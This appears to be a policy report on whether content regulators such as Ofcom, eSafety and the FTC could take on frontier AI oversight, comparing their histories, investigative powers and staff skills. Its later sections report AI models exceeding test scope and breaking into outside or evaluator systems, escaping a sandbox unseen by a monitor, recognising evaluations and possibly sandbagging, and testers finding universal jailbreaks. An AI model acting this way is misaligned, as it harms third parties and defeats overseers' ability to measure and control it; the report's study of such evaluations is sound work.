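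The legal basis was weak. Foote and Mnookin (1980) pointed out in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* that the FTC relied mainly on "unfairness", which had few precedents, when it could have chosen the better-established standard of deception. They quoted FTC chairman Michael Pertschuk, who began an explanation of the project with "Setting legal theory aside".

The proposal attracted more than 60,000 pages of comments. The Washington Post, until then an ally of the FTC, warned in an editorial that the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny". *Stoning the National Nanny* (Pertschuk, 1981), a lecture on the episode, opens with that editorial. Entire industries asked Congress to limit the agency's authority or exempt them from it. Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly shut down in the spring of 1980.

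In the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, the U.S. Congress then barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for the children's advertising rule or any substantially similar one. It also withheld money until 1982 for any new rule against unfair advertising. Kintner, Smith and Goldston, in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, noted that the FTC kept its basic enforcement powers. But after the FTC formally dropped the proposal in 1981, more than a decade passed before Congress was willing to reauthorise the agency.

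The FTC faced practical as well as political problems. Its staff concluded that children aged six and under could not evaluate advertising, but they found no workable way to protect them, partly because older children watched the same programmes. Beales argued that the agency had done well against harms that parents could not prevent, such as hidden telephone charges and the secret collection of children's data, but had failed when it seemed to take over decisions that parents could make themselves.

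By that test, frontier oversight has a stronger justification, because parents cannot protect their children from an engineered pandemic. However, blocking a major model would threaten several industries at once, from cloud computing to the companies that build products on the model. The children's advertising rule would have protected a sympathetic group, and it still failed against similarly broad opposition.

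Techdirt compares the episode with the FTC's July 2026 proposal on the accuracy of AI models, although the White House supports that proposal.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting duties

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) illustrates a different danger, that of giving a regulator conflicting duties. In 1954 Congress told it to continue making nuclear weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards. Walker and Wellock, both historians at the AEC's successor, concluded in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that these duties "proved to be incompatible" in one agency.

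The AEC took money from safety research on existing reactors to develop a new type, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests suggested that emergency cooling systems might not work as designed. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, because it feared licensing delays. Walker and Wellock add that the regulatory staff imposed many safety requirements against the industry's wishes. But the agency's conduct had given people good reason to doubt its assurances.

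By 1974, the nuclear industry's supporters and critics agreed that promoting it and regulating it should be the jobs of different agencies (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Our History*). Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that October. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over energy research (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC continued the licensing and rule-making work of the AEC's regulatory staff, so a government can separate a regulator from a promoter without rebuilding the regulator from scratch.

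The NRC's independence did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor core melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the signs. Regulators had prepared mainly for a break in a large pipe. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The NRC responded by creating an office to analyse data from operating plants and stationing at least two inspectors at each site. The evaluators Dario Amodei proposes placing inside AI companies would resemble these resident inspectors, and the missed warnings are a strong argument for having one body study every developer's incident reports.

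Of the agencies that regulate harmful content, the European Commission's technology department comes closest to repeating the AEC's mistake, because it funds the industry it regulates. Ofcom must consider economic growth, but it does not run programmes to develop AI. One advantage of starting AI oversight with content regulation is that it rarely requires an agency to promote the industry.

### What the successful expansions share

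| Expansion | Legal basis | Main trigger | Change in staff or methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 1938 | New statute | Sulfanilamide deaths | Review of safety evidence before sale |
| FDA, 1962 | New statute | Thalidomide | Review of clinical trials and of older drugs |
| FTC, 1938 | New statute | Defeat in the Supreme Court | No need to prove harm to competitors |
| FTC, privacy from 1995 | Mostly existing law | Growth of the internet | Settlements; specialist division from 2006 |
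| Ofcom, online safety | New statute | Long public concern | 346 staff before the law passed |
| eSafety, 2015 to 2021 | Several new statutes | Public concern; Christchurch | From single complaints to industry codes |

A new statute was the most common factor in the expansion of regulators' oversight. The only partial exception was privacy, where the FTC used a power it already had over companies it already regulated, though Congress later added specific privacy laws.

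A visible disaster is less necessary than the FDA's history suggests. Disasters sped up bills that officials and legislators had already prepared, and in 1938 one also made the law stronger. Without that preparation, Congress might have passed a hurried law or none at all. A disaster can also lead a government to create a new agency instead of enlarging an old one, as Australia did in 2026 after an OpenAI agent gained access to a government health portal.

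The evidence on funding is mixed. Ofcom received money years before it had duties to enforce, while eSafety had to wait for it. Specialists seem to matter most when the new task requires scientific judgement, as reviewing the thalidomide application did. FTC lawyers could handle privacy for a decade without a separate division because comparing a company's conduct with its promises is ordinary legal work.

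### Reputation and reluctance

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributed the FDA's rise to its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies, journalists and legislators. He distinguished several kinds of reputation, including for technical skill, protecting people and fair procedure. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide strengthened the FDA's reputation for skill and protection. FDA reviewers had also begun in the 1950s to consider whether drugs worked, so the 1962 law partly confirmed what they were already doing.

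Content-harm agencies have mostly earned their reputations by protecting people. Engineers at AI developers will want to know whether the regulator understands their models, and a record of removing abusive images will not persuade them that it does. Ofcom's watermark experiments are a modest way to build a technical reputation. A content-harm agency that wanted to oversee frontier AI could publish more work like this before Parliament or Congress chose a regulator.

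An agency may not want a broader role. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often value autonomy more than growth. They tend to avoid tasks that differ from the agency's main mission or would bring it new enemies, and staff put less effort into work that doesn't fit its culture.

The AEC behaved much as Wilson would predict when people complained that nuclear plants were heating rivers and harming fish. It replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills to give it broader authority unless fossil fuel plants faced the same rules. When a new environmental law took effect in 1970, the AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, partly because reactor applications had "all but overwhelmed" its staff. A federal court rejected this approach, ruling that it "makes a mockery of the Act".

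Victims' complaints give content-harm regulators a similar incentive. Ofcom reduced the problem for online safety by creating a separate group with its own staff. A frontier AI unit inside a content regulator would probably need the same protection, including a budget that managers could not divert to respond to a scandal.

### US limits on growth by interpretation

The FTC's route into privacy would now be harder to repeat on a large scale. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency plan that relied on a seldom-used part of an old law to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization", a rule lawyers call the major questions doctrine.

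In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about who should pay for observers on fishing boats, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, though Congress can still write a statute that leaves a choice to an agency.

The FDA had earlier met a similar obstacle when it claimed in 1996 that its powers over drugs and medical devices covered cigarettes. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009.

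Suppose the FTC announced that releasing a frontier model without government testing was an unfair practice. The law now defines unfairness narrowly, partly because of the fight over children's advertising. The agency would have to show that the release was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. Consumers cannot avoid a biological attack, but the agency would struggle to prove that one was likely and to weigh that harm against a popular model's benefits. A judge would probably also find that Congress had not clearly authorised a consumer protection agency to decide which AI models may be released.

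The agency can still expand its role a little through individual cases, such as one over a developer's broken safety promise, but a general duty to test or approve models would almost certainly need a new statute. Britain and Australia also need legislation for a major expansion, but their governments have a better chance of passing it because they usually control the lower house of parliament. In Britain, section 216A already allows some expansion without a new statute.

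### The problem of looking only at survivors

The FDA, the FTC, Ofcom and eSafety all survive, so their histories can make expansion look easier than it is. A fair test would also include regulators that took on wider duties and failed. The Interstate Commerce Commission began with railways in 1887 and added road haulage in 1935. It too had a new statute and specialist staff, but Congress abolished it in 1995 after decades of criticism that its rules kept prices high. Other narrow agencies never expand, such as the Phone-paid Services Authority, which regulated charges for premium telephone services until Ofcom recently absorbed it.

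Studying only the agencies that succeeded cannot show how much a feature they share contributed to their success. If most of the agencies that failed also received new statutes, a new statute may be necessary for expansion but a poor predictor of whether the expansion will go well. The written record is also biased, because several accounts of the FDA, the FTC and the NRC come from the agencies themselves, which have reason to present their growth as a sensible response to public need.

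The successful expansions were also smaller steps than moving from harmful content to frontier AI. When the FDA's powers grew in 1938 and 1962, it was still regulating drugs, often from the same manufacturers, and the FTC's privacy lawyers were still looking for broken promises. Ofcom is a closer comparison, because it had to learn an unfamiliar technology and deal with thousands of foreign companies. But it has had its full online safety powers for less than two years and has not yet decided its case against X.

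## Investigative powers compared

A legislature that extended a content regulator's remit to frontier AI would probably start from the regulator's existing investigative powers. Most of these powers let the regulator obtain documents and written answers. Few let it examine a model, and most are useless if only the developer's staff can use the model.

### What each regulator can compel

The penalties in this table are for refusing to cooperate. Some of the laws have higher penalties for breaking their main rules.

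| Law and regulator | What the regulator can compel | Maximum penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 20 (FTC) | Documents, written answers and testimony, through a civil investigative demand | None until a court orders compliance, then punishment for contempt |
| FTC Act, section 6(b) (FTC) | Written reports on a company's business and practices | About $700 a day |
| Online Safety Act 2023 (Ofcom) | Information, live tests, expert reports, interviews, entry to premises and audits | £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is higher; prison for some offences |
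| Online Safety Act 2021 (eSafety) | Reports on how a service meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations | A$825,000 a day |
| Digital Services Act (European Commission) | Information, interviews, inspections, access to databases and algorithms, yearly audits and data for researchers | 1% of global turnover, plus up to 5% of daily turnover until the company complies |
| AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 (European Commission) | Documents, access to models and corrective measures | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

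The FTC uses a civil investigative demand when it suspects that someone has broken a law it enforces. It sent one to Media Matters in 2025. If the recipient ignores the demand, the FTC must ask a federal court to order compliance, and the recipient risks punishment only by defying that order. This requirement protects companies from abusive inquiries but can delay legitimate ones by months.

The FTC can issue a section 6(b) order without suspecting wrongdoing, and it used this power to study companion chatbots. A federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more companies, which helps to explain why the chatbot study covered seven companies and the earlier social media study nine. This limit would hardly matter for frontier AI because there are so few leading developers. The penalty for not answering is a bigger weakness, since $700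 a day is trivial to a large company. If a company still refused, the government would have to go to court to get an answer.

Ofcom has the widest range of powers. Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it can demand any information it needs for its online safety work. An official can also watch remotely while a service's algorithms operate, or while the company performs a test Ofcom has specified. Ofcom could use this power to see what a platform recommends to children, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers* (2025). Ofcom must keep such demands proportionate to its purpose. It can also interview staff, enter premises, audit a company and require a report from a "skilled person", an independent expert whom the company pays.

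Ofcom's published cases mostly involve written requests. In September 2026, it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering an information notice (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can also demand answers from a company without opening a case against it, as it was still doing with xAI about Grok in February. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* covers criminal liability as well as fines, and someone who knowingly supplies false information can go to prison. Ofcom does not appear to have announced any use of remote viewing or skilled persons' reports, so it is hard to judge how well they work.

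eSafety's reporting notices are narrower. They can require a company to explain how it meets the government's safety expectations, as the four companion app companies had to, but not to open its software to inspection. eSafety has penalised a company for poor answers. In October 2023 it fined X A$610,500 for not fully answering questions about child abuse material. X argued that it no longer had to answer because Twitter, the company that received the notice, had merged into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected that argument a year later.

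The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the Commission powers that EU competition officials have long used, including interviews and inspections of a company's premises. During an inspection, officials can ask staff to explain how an algorithm works, though the Commission does not appear to have announced an on-site inspection under the DSA. The Commission can also order a platform to open its databases and algorithms. In January 2025 it asked X for access to some of its technical interfaces so that officials could study how the platform moderated content and how accounts went viral. The Act also requires platforms to pay for yearly audits and share data with researchers, and a company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to 6 percent of turnover.

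*Article 91* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request the records that a developer must keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can use independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this procedure to EU competition law.

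The Act calls these corrective measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for withholding information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a corrective measure. The article does not contain the lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover that Christoph gave for refusing information or access. The AI Act is therefore harsher than the DSA on a company that will not cooperate, though its top fine is half as large.

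So far the Commission has used its power to request documents. Its first requests, in August, included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have ordered an evaluation or a corrective measure. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models sold before August 2025 into compliance.

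### One question under each law

Suppose an American developer has trained a model that its engineers use every day but customers cannot access. A regulator wants to know whether the model gives serious help with cyberattacks, and what the developer found in its own tests.

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model undergoing a cybersecurity test had guessed login details and got into three outside companies' systems, an incident similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

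**The FTC** could get part of the answer by ordering the developer to report which hacking tests it ran and what they found. Section 6(b) lets the agency require reports on the business and practices of almost any company engaged in commerce, whether or not consumers use its products. The order would give officials a written report but not a model to test. To demand more through a civil investigative demand, the FTC would have to be investigating a possible violation. Such an investigation would be difficult if no consumer had used the model, unless the developer had broken a public promise about it.

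The FTC also does not appear to have a secure facility for running such a model, so it would have to accept much of the report without verifying it. Even if the findings were alarming, section 6(b) would not let it order the developer to act on them.

**Ofcom** probably could not ask about an internal model, because an information notice must serve its online safety functions. If the developer offers a chatbot that searches the web, Ofcom can ask about that service, but the internal model is not part of it. Ofcom would have a better case if the developer was about to put the model into the chatbot, since the company would first have to update its risk assessment. Even then, the assessment would concern illegal content, and the Act's original list of priority offences did not include computer hacking. That omission could also limit section 216A, the new power over AI services, which is partly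 defined by those offences.

Ofcom's investigative powers would suit frontier AI well if Parliament gave it jurisdiction. Ofcom could require a developer to run a set of hacking tests on its model, and could watch the results remotely without holding a copy. But the developer's staff would operate the model, so Ofcom would need experts who could tell whether the staff had used weak prompts or disabled tools that a real attacker would have.

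**eSafety** could not ask about the model until the developer launched a chatbot based on it, because eSafety's notices apply only to online services that Australians can use. It could then ask about red-teaming, as it did with the companion apps, but any dangerous capability would already be available to the public.

From January 2027, the Commission's DSA teams will be able to ask OpenAI about ChatGPT's search function, including how OpenAI tested the algorithms behind it. An internal model would fall within the DSA only if it was a "related system", perhaps because OpenAI used it to filter search results. Developers without a designated service, apparently including Anthropic, have no such duties under the DSA.

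**The AI Office** has the best chance of a full answer, but the developer could dispute whether the AI Act covers the model. A developer's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market. According to *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles, building the model into the company's own AI system and putting that system into service counts as placing it on the market. The recital exempts models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, limits this exemption to models without systemic risk, so a model good enough at hacking to worry a regulator would probably not qualify for it.

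The developer could still argue that it never put the system into service in the EU, because only engineers in California used it. Pistillo suggests that the Act could apply anyway if staff in a European office used the system or its output. The developer could also point to two research exemptions, one for testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and one for models made solely for scientific research.

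Pistillo's employer, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers the scientific exemption narrow. Its paper *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that research aimed at improving a product would not qualify. This reading is sensible, since a developer could otherwise avoid the Act by describing all its internal work as science. However, Apollo's wider case for covering internal models relies heavily on Recital 97, and recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not themselves create duties. Apollo itself calls the question open.

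The AI Office has a stronger case if the developer intends to sell the model later, because the duty to assess systemic risks then covers development before release. Its case is hardest to make for a model the developer never plans to sell.

If the Act does apply, the AI Office could demand the developer's test results and then check them by testing the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the rules for this. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The developer may have to provide the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access its own employees have. Evaluators can inspect and change the state of the system as they interact with it. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that it cannot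 see what the evaluators are looking for. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

None of the content laws is as specific as the AI Act about access to a model. But the Act's rules still leave practical problems. Officials would have to protect any weights they copied, and if they tested the model at the company instead, they would depend on its equipment.

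In spring 2026, EU officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber risks, but the Commission could not yet compel access. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it would make sure it got access if needed once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the parties still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA was then due to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic's offer was voluntary, and developers likewise choose what to share with Britain's AI Security Institute.

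The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act before a model's release. In urgent cases, if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that an implementing regulation cannot add them. An order not to sell a model would also have no effect if the model is used only inside the company. The Commission would have to order the company's engineers to stop using it, and the regulation does not mention such an order.

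### Whom legislatures chose for frontier duties

California, New York and the EU have written rules specifically for frontier developers, and none of them has assigned oversight of those developers to a dedicated content regulator.

| Law | Who receives safety reports | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
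| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | European Commission | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts these assessments and the incident reports from public records requests, so developers can report a weakness without revealing it to attackers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

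Because SB 53 expressly covers internal use, the Office of Emergency Services could receive a summary of the developer's hacking assessment without asking for it. But the law does not let the office demand the full test results or the model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that just made human hackers much more effective might not count.

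California had considered a more powerful body. *SB 1047* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to receive incident reports. A later version would have given the attorney general access to developers' safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Early drafts of SB 53 then directed incident reports to the attorney general and would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the audit requirement and redirected the reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

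New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendments brought the law closer to SB 53, cut the penalties and created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

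US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill, introduced in September, would place the board in the department that already houses CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, rather than in the FTC.

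None of these legislatures appears to have seriously debated using a content regulator. The simplest explanation for California and New York is that neither state has an equivalent of Ofcom. Their attorneys general enforce content laws along with much of the rest of state law, and California's ordered xAI to stop abuses involving Grok in January 2026. The attorneys general also got powers over frontier developers, but mainly because they are their states' chief lawyers rather than because they enforce content law.

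The offices chosen to receive reports have experience that regulating content rarely provides. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates disaster response, so an alert about an escaped AI agent fits its usual work. New York's financial regulator is used to examining companies' confidential records and already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks. The FTC's lawyers also handle confidential records, but they usually investigate individual violations rather than supervise a company continuously.

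The EU is the only one of the three that already had a specialist content enforcer. Its legislators gave the new powers to the Commission, which enforces the DSA, but the Commission created a separate AI Office for the work. The DSA teams supervise services that people use, and enforcing the new law required officials who could supervise the models themselves.

### Powers that other laws could copy

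Of the four agencies, Ofcom has the investigative powers that would be easiest to adapt to frontier AI. If Parliament added frontier oversight to Ofcom's functions and frontier developers to the list of companies that must cooperate, most of these powers would need few other changes. An evaluation firm could serve as the skilled person, and Ofcom could interview engineers about a test that their managers had described too favourably. The remote viewing power would need a further amendment, because it applies to systems "used by a service" and an internal model may not be part of a service.

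Parliament has extended an investigative power from one field of regulation to another before. Britain's financial regulators had required skilled persons' reports from banks for years before Parliament gave Ofcom the same power over online platforms.

The AI Office could also benefit from the DSA's powers to conduct interviews and inspect companies' premises, which Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not provide. Access to a model can show what it does, but not whether a developer's managers ignored a warning from their engineers. EU legislators could close this gap by extending the DSA powers to providers of general-purpose models.

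The FTC's section 6(b) power needs almost no change in scope to cover frontier AI developers, but Congress would have to raise the penalty for refusing to answer and give the agency a way to check the answers. eSafety's reporting notices could also be extended to developers, though they too would produce only the company's own account.

The DSA's rules on researcher access are a poor template for overseeing frontier AI. Researchers normally publish what they find, and a detailed account of how a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers could help others do the same. Approved evaluators with a legal duty of secrecy, like the experts the Commission can appoint under the AI Act, would be safer.

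A change of scope would not give the FTC, Ofcom or eSafety the right to run their own tests on an unreleased model or to delay its release during testing. Legislators would have to write those powers separately, and could start from the detailed wording in the EU's implementing regulation. They should also follow SB 53 and state that the law covers internal use, because otherwise a regulator could spend months in court arguing over whether it may examine the model.

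## Trust-and-safety skills and the skills of frontier model evaluation

An agency can make little use of a legal right to test an unreleased model if its staff cannot design the test or interpret the result. Content regulators have learned a good deal about trust and safety by questioning the platforms that do this work. Evaluating frontier models involves some of the same methods but is a different job.

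### A week in each job

A trust and safety specialist at a social network spends much of the week on a queue of user reports and automatic flags. The specialist might check how long victims waited for a response and how often appeals overturned reviewers' decisions. The specialist might also have two reviewers judge the same few hundred images, because frequent disagreement usually means that a rule is unclear. A typical dispute is whether a swimwear picture counts as "sexualised", a question that affected the estimates of Grok's output. Other work might include tracing a group of accounts that repost the same intimate images under new names, or adjusting the score at which software hides a picture. A threat against a named child goes to the police the same day. The specialist may also help the company's lawyers answer an information notice, and someone with similar knowledge at Ofcom or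 eSafety checks the reply for omissions.

Evaluators organize their week around experiments. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a research job advertisement that closed in September 2026, lists typical projects, including building automated attacks on a model's safeguards, studying how someone could corrupt a model through its training data, and writing reports that developers can act on. An evaluator might spend two days building a simulated company network, have a model attack it several hundred times overnight, and use the rest of the week to read the records.

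Interpreting a failed attempt takes time because the model may have lacked the skill, it may have refused, or the test may have been broken. The AI Security Institute once misconfigured a cyber test so that no model could have solved it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert.

### Finding 100 images in a million

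Detection is difficult in large part because the content a platform is looking for is rare. Suppose users upload a million images, of which 100 are abusive. The platform's classifier, software that sorts images into categories, catches 99 percent of the abusive images and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
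| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, or about 1 percent, are correct. At 30 seconds an image, reviewers would need 84 hours to check them all.

Raising the catch rate would hardly help, since the classifier misses only one abusive image. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image in 10,000, it would make about 100 mistakes, and about half of its flags would be right. The share of correct flags also depends on where the platform uses the classifier. On a site where a tenth of the images were abusive, about 92 percent of the original version's flags would be right.

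A regulator needs this arithmetic to judge a company's claims. A platform that advertises a "99 percent accurate" filter has not said how many innocent users' pictures it removes, or whether it employs enough people to check what the filter flags.

### No success in 300 attempts

Evaluators often have to interpret tests in which the model never succeeds. Suppose a model fails in all 300 attempts to break into a simulated network. If its true success rate were 1 percent, the probability of 300 independent failures would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9 percent, so the evaluator can state with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit after *n* failures and no successes is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

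A success rate just under 1 percent could still be dangerous, because an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator could lower the limit to 0.1 percent with about 3,000 failures in a row, but that is expensive if each attempt occupies an AI agent for hours. The attempts must also be independent and varied, because 300 runs of one puzzle reveal little about other puzzles.

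An evaluator who runs a test only a few times can miss even a common problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one AISI cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the test only five times would have had about a 31 percent chance of missing the problem.

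The 1 percent limit also applies only under the conditions tested. A real attacker might write better prompts, give the model better tools or let it work longer. Evaluators therefore try to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation, before they treat its failures as evidence. They also have to rule out their own mistakes, since any model would fail a broken test like AISI's 300 times.

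A model's success rate depends on which runs the evaluator counts. AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, succeeded in 45 percent of the runs in which it made an attempt, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But it refused in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent overall. The higher figure is more relevant when a user has found a way around the refusals.

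### Whether the model was trying

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas an image stays the same when a classifier inspects it. In one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI summarised the work behind this figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

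Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. If a model recognised a dangerous-capability test and chose to fail, its 300 failures would all result from that choice, so evaluators could not infer from them any limit on what the model could do when it tried. Running the test another 3,000 times would not help.

A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so the 96 percent figure does not show that the model was sandbagging. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but its belief about the test's purpose did matter. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved its score substantially in opposite directions. All six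 models did worse in the tests than in real use, so a test can also make a model look less safe than it is.

That is only partly reassuring. Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents responded to warnings and restrictions, not whether the agents hid a dangerous skill. The researchers could also check the tests against real use, which an evaluator cannot do for a model that nobody has used yet.

In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers found evidence inside the model linking its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need to know both to correct a test result.

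Methods for detecting sandbagging are still experimental. The AI Security Institute published a comparison of ten of them in December 2025. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of that month's research, describes work with "password-locked" models, which researchers train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Two kinds of further training failed to restore the models' full performance. According to the digest, models that learned to sandbag on their own might be harder to detect than password-locked ones, while models that wrote out their strategy might be easier.

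### Where the skills overlap

In both jobs, specialists work against people who adapt. Someone who has watched abusers crop a banned image, misspell a search term and return under a new name will expect a safeguard to fail in ways its designer missed. AISI's testers approach models with the same expectation. They measure, among other things, how long they need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although testers could still bypass every system's safeguards. Ofcom's watermark experiment was a simpler test of the same kind.

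Knowledge of abuse patterns is useful too. A careful user might split a harmful project into many innocent-looking questions, just as a network of abusers splits its activity among many accounts. One project in AISI's advertisement is a benchmark for spotting misuse across multiple interactions with a model, and people who have traced abusive networks could help design it.

The two sets of skills match most closely in auditing safeguards. AISI built a monitor to detect models that cheat in its tests. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then used cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. This is the million-image problem applied to test records, and a trust and safety analyst would need little retraining to work on it.

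Both fields also require incident handling. Trust and safety teams know how to rank urgent reports, preserve evidence and contact the people affected. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of the tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI resumed most testing about eight weeks after publishing its incident report. A content specialist could have run much of the response but would probably have needed engineers to redesign the tests.

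### What content work does not teach

The first gap is knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in subjects including cyber, chemistry and biology. An evaluator has to recognise whether an answer would help an expert or merely repeats a textbook. Content moderators can learn to identify most abusive images from a written rule, but a rule can't replace the years of laboratory experience that an evaluator's judgement requires.

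Frontier model evaluation also requires **machine-learning engineering**. A trust and safety analyst can adjust a classifier without having trained a large model. AISI asks applicants for hands-on research experience with language models and a record of publishing at leading conferences or in journals. Evaluators need that background to fine-tune a model, build the software around it, and notice when a poor result comes from their own code.

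Content regulators already protect sensitive material, and the FTC planned an isolated system for abusive images. **Secure computing** means something different for evaluators because a model, unlike an image, can act on its own. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, to match what a real attacker would have, and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its public models.

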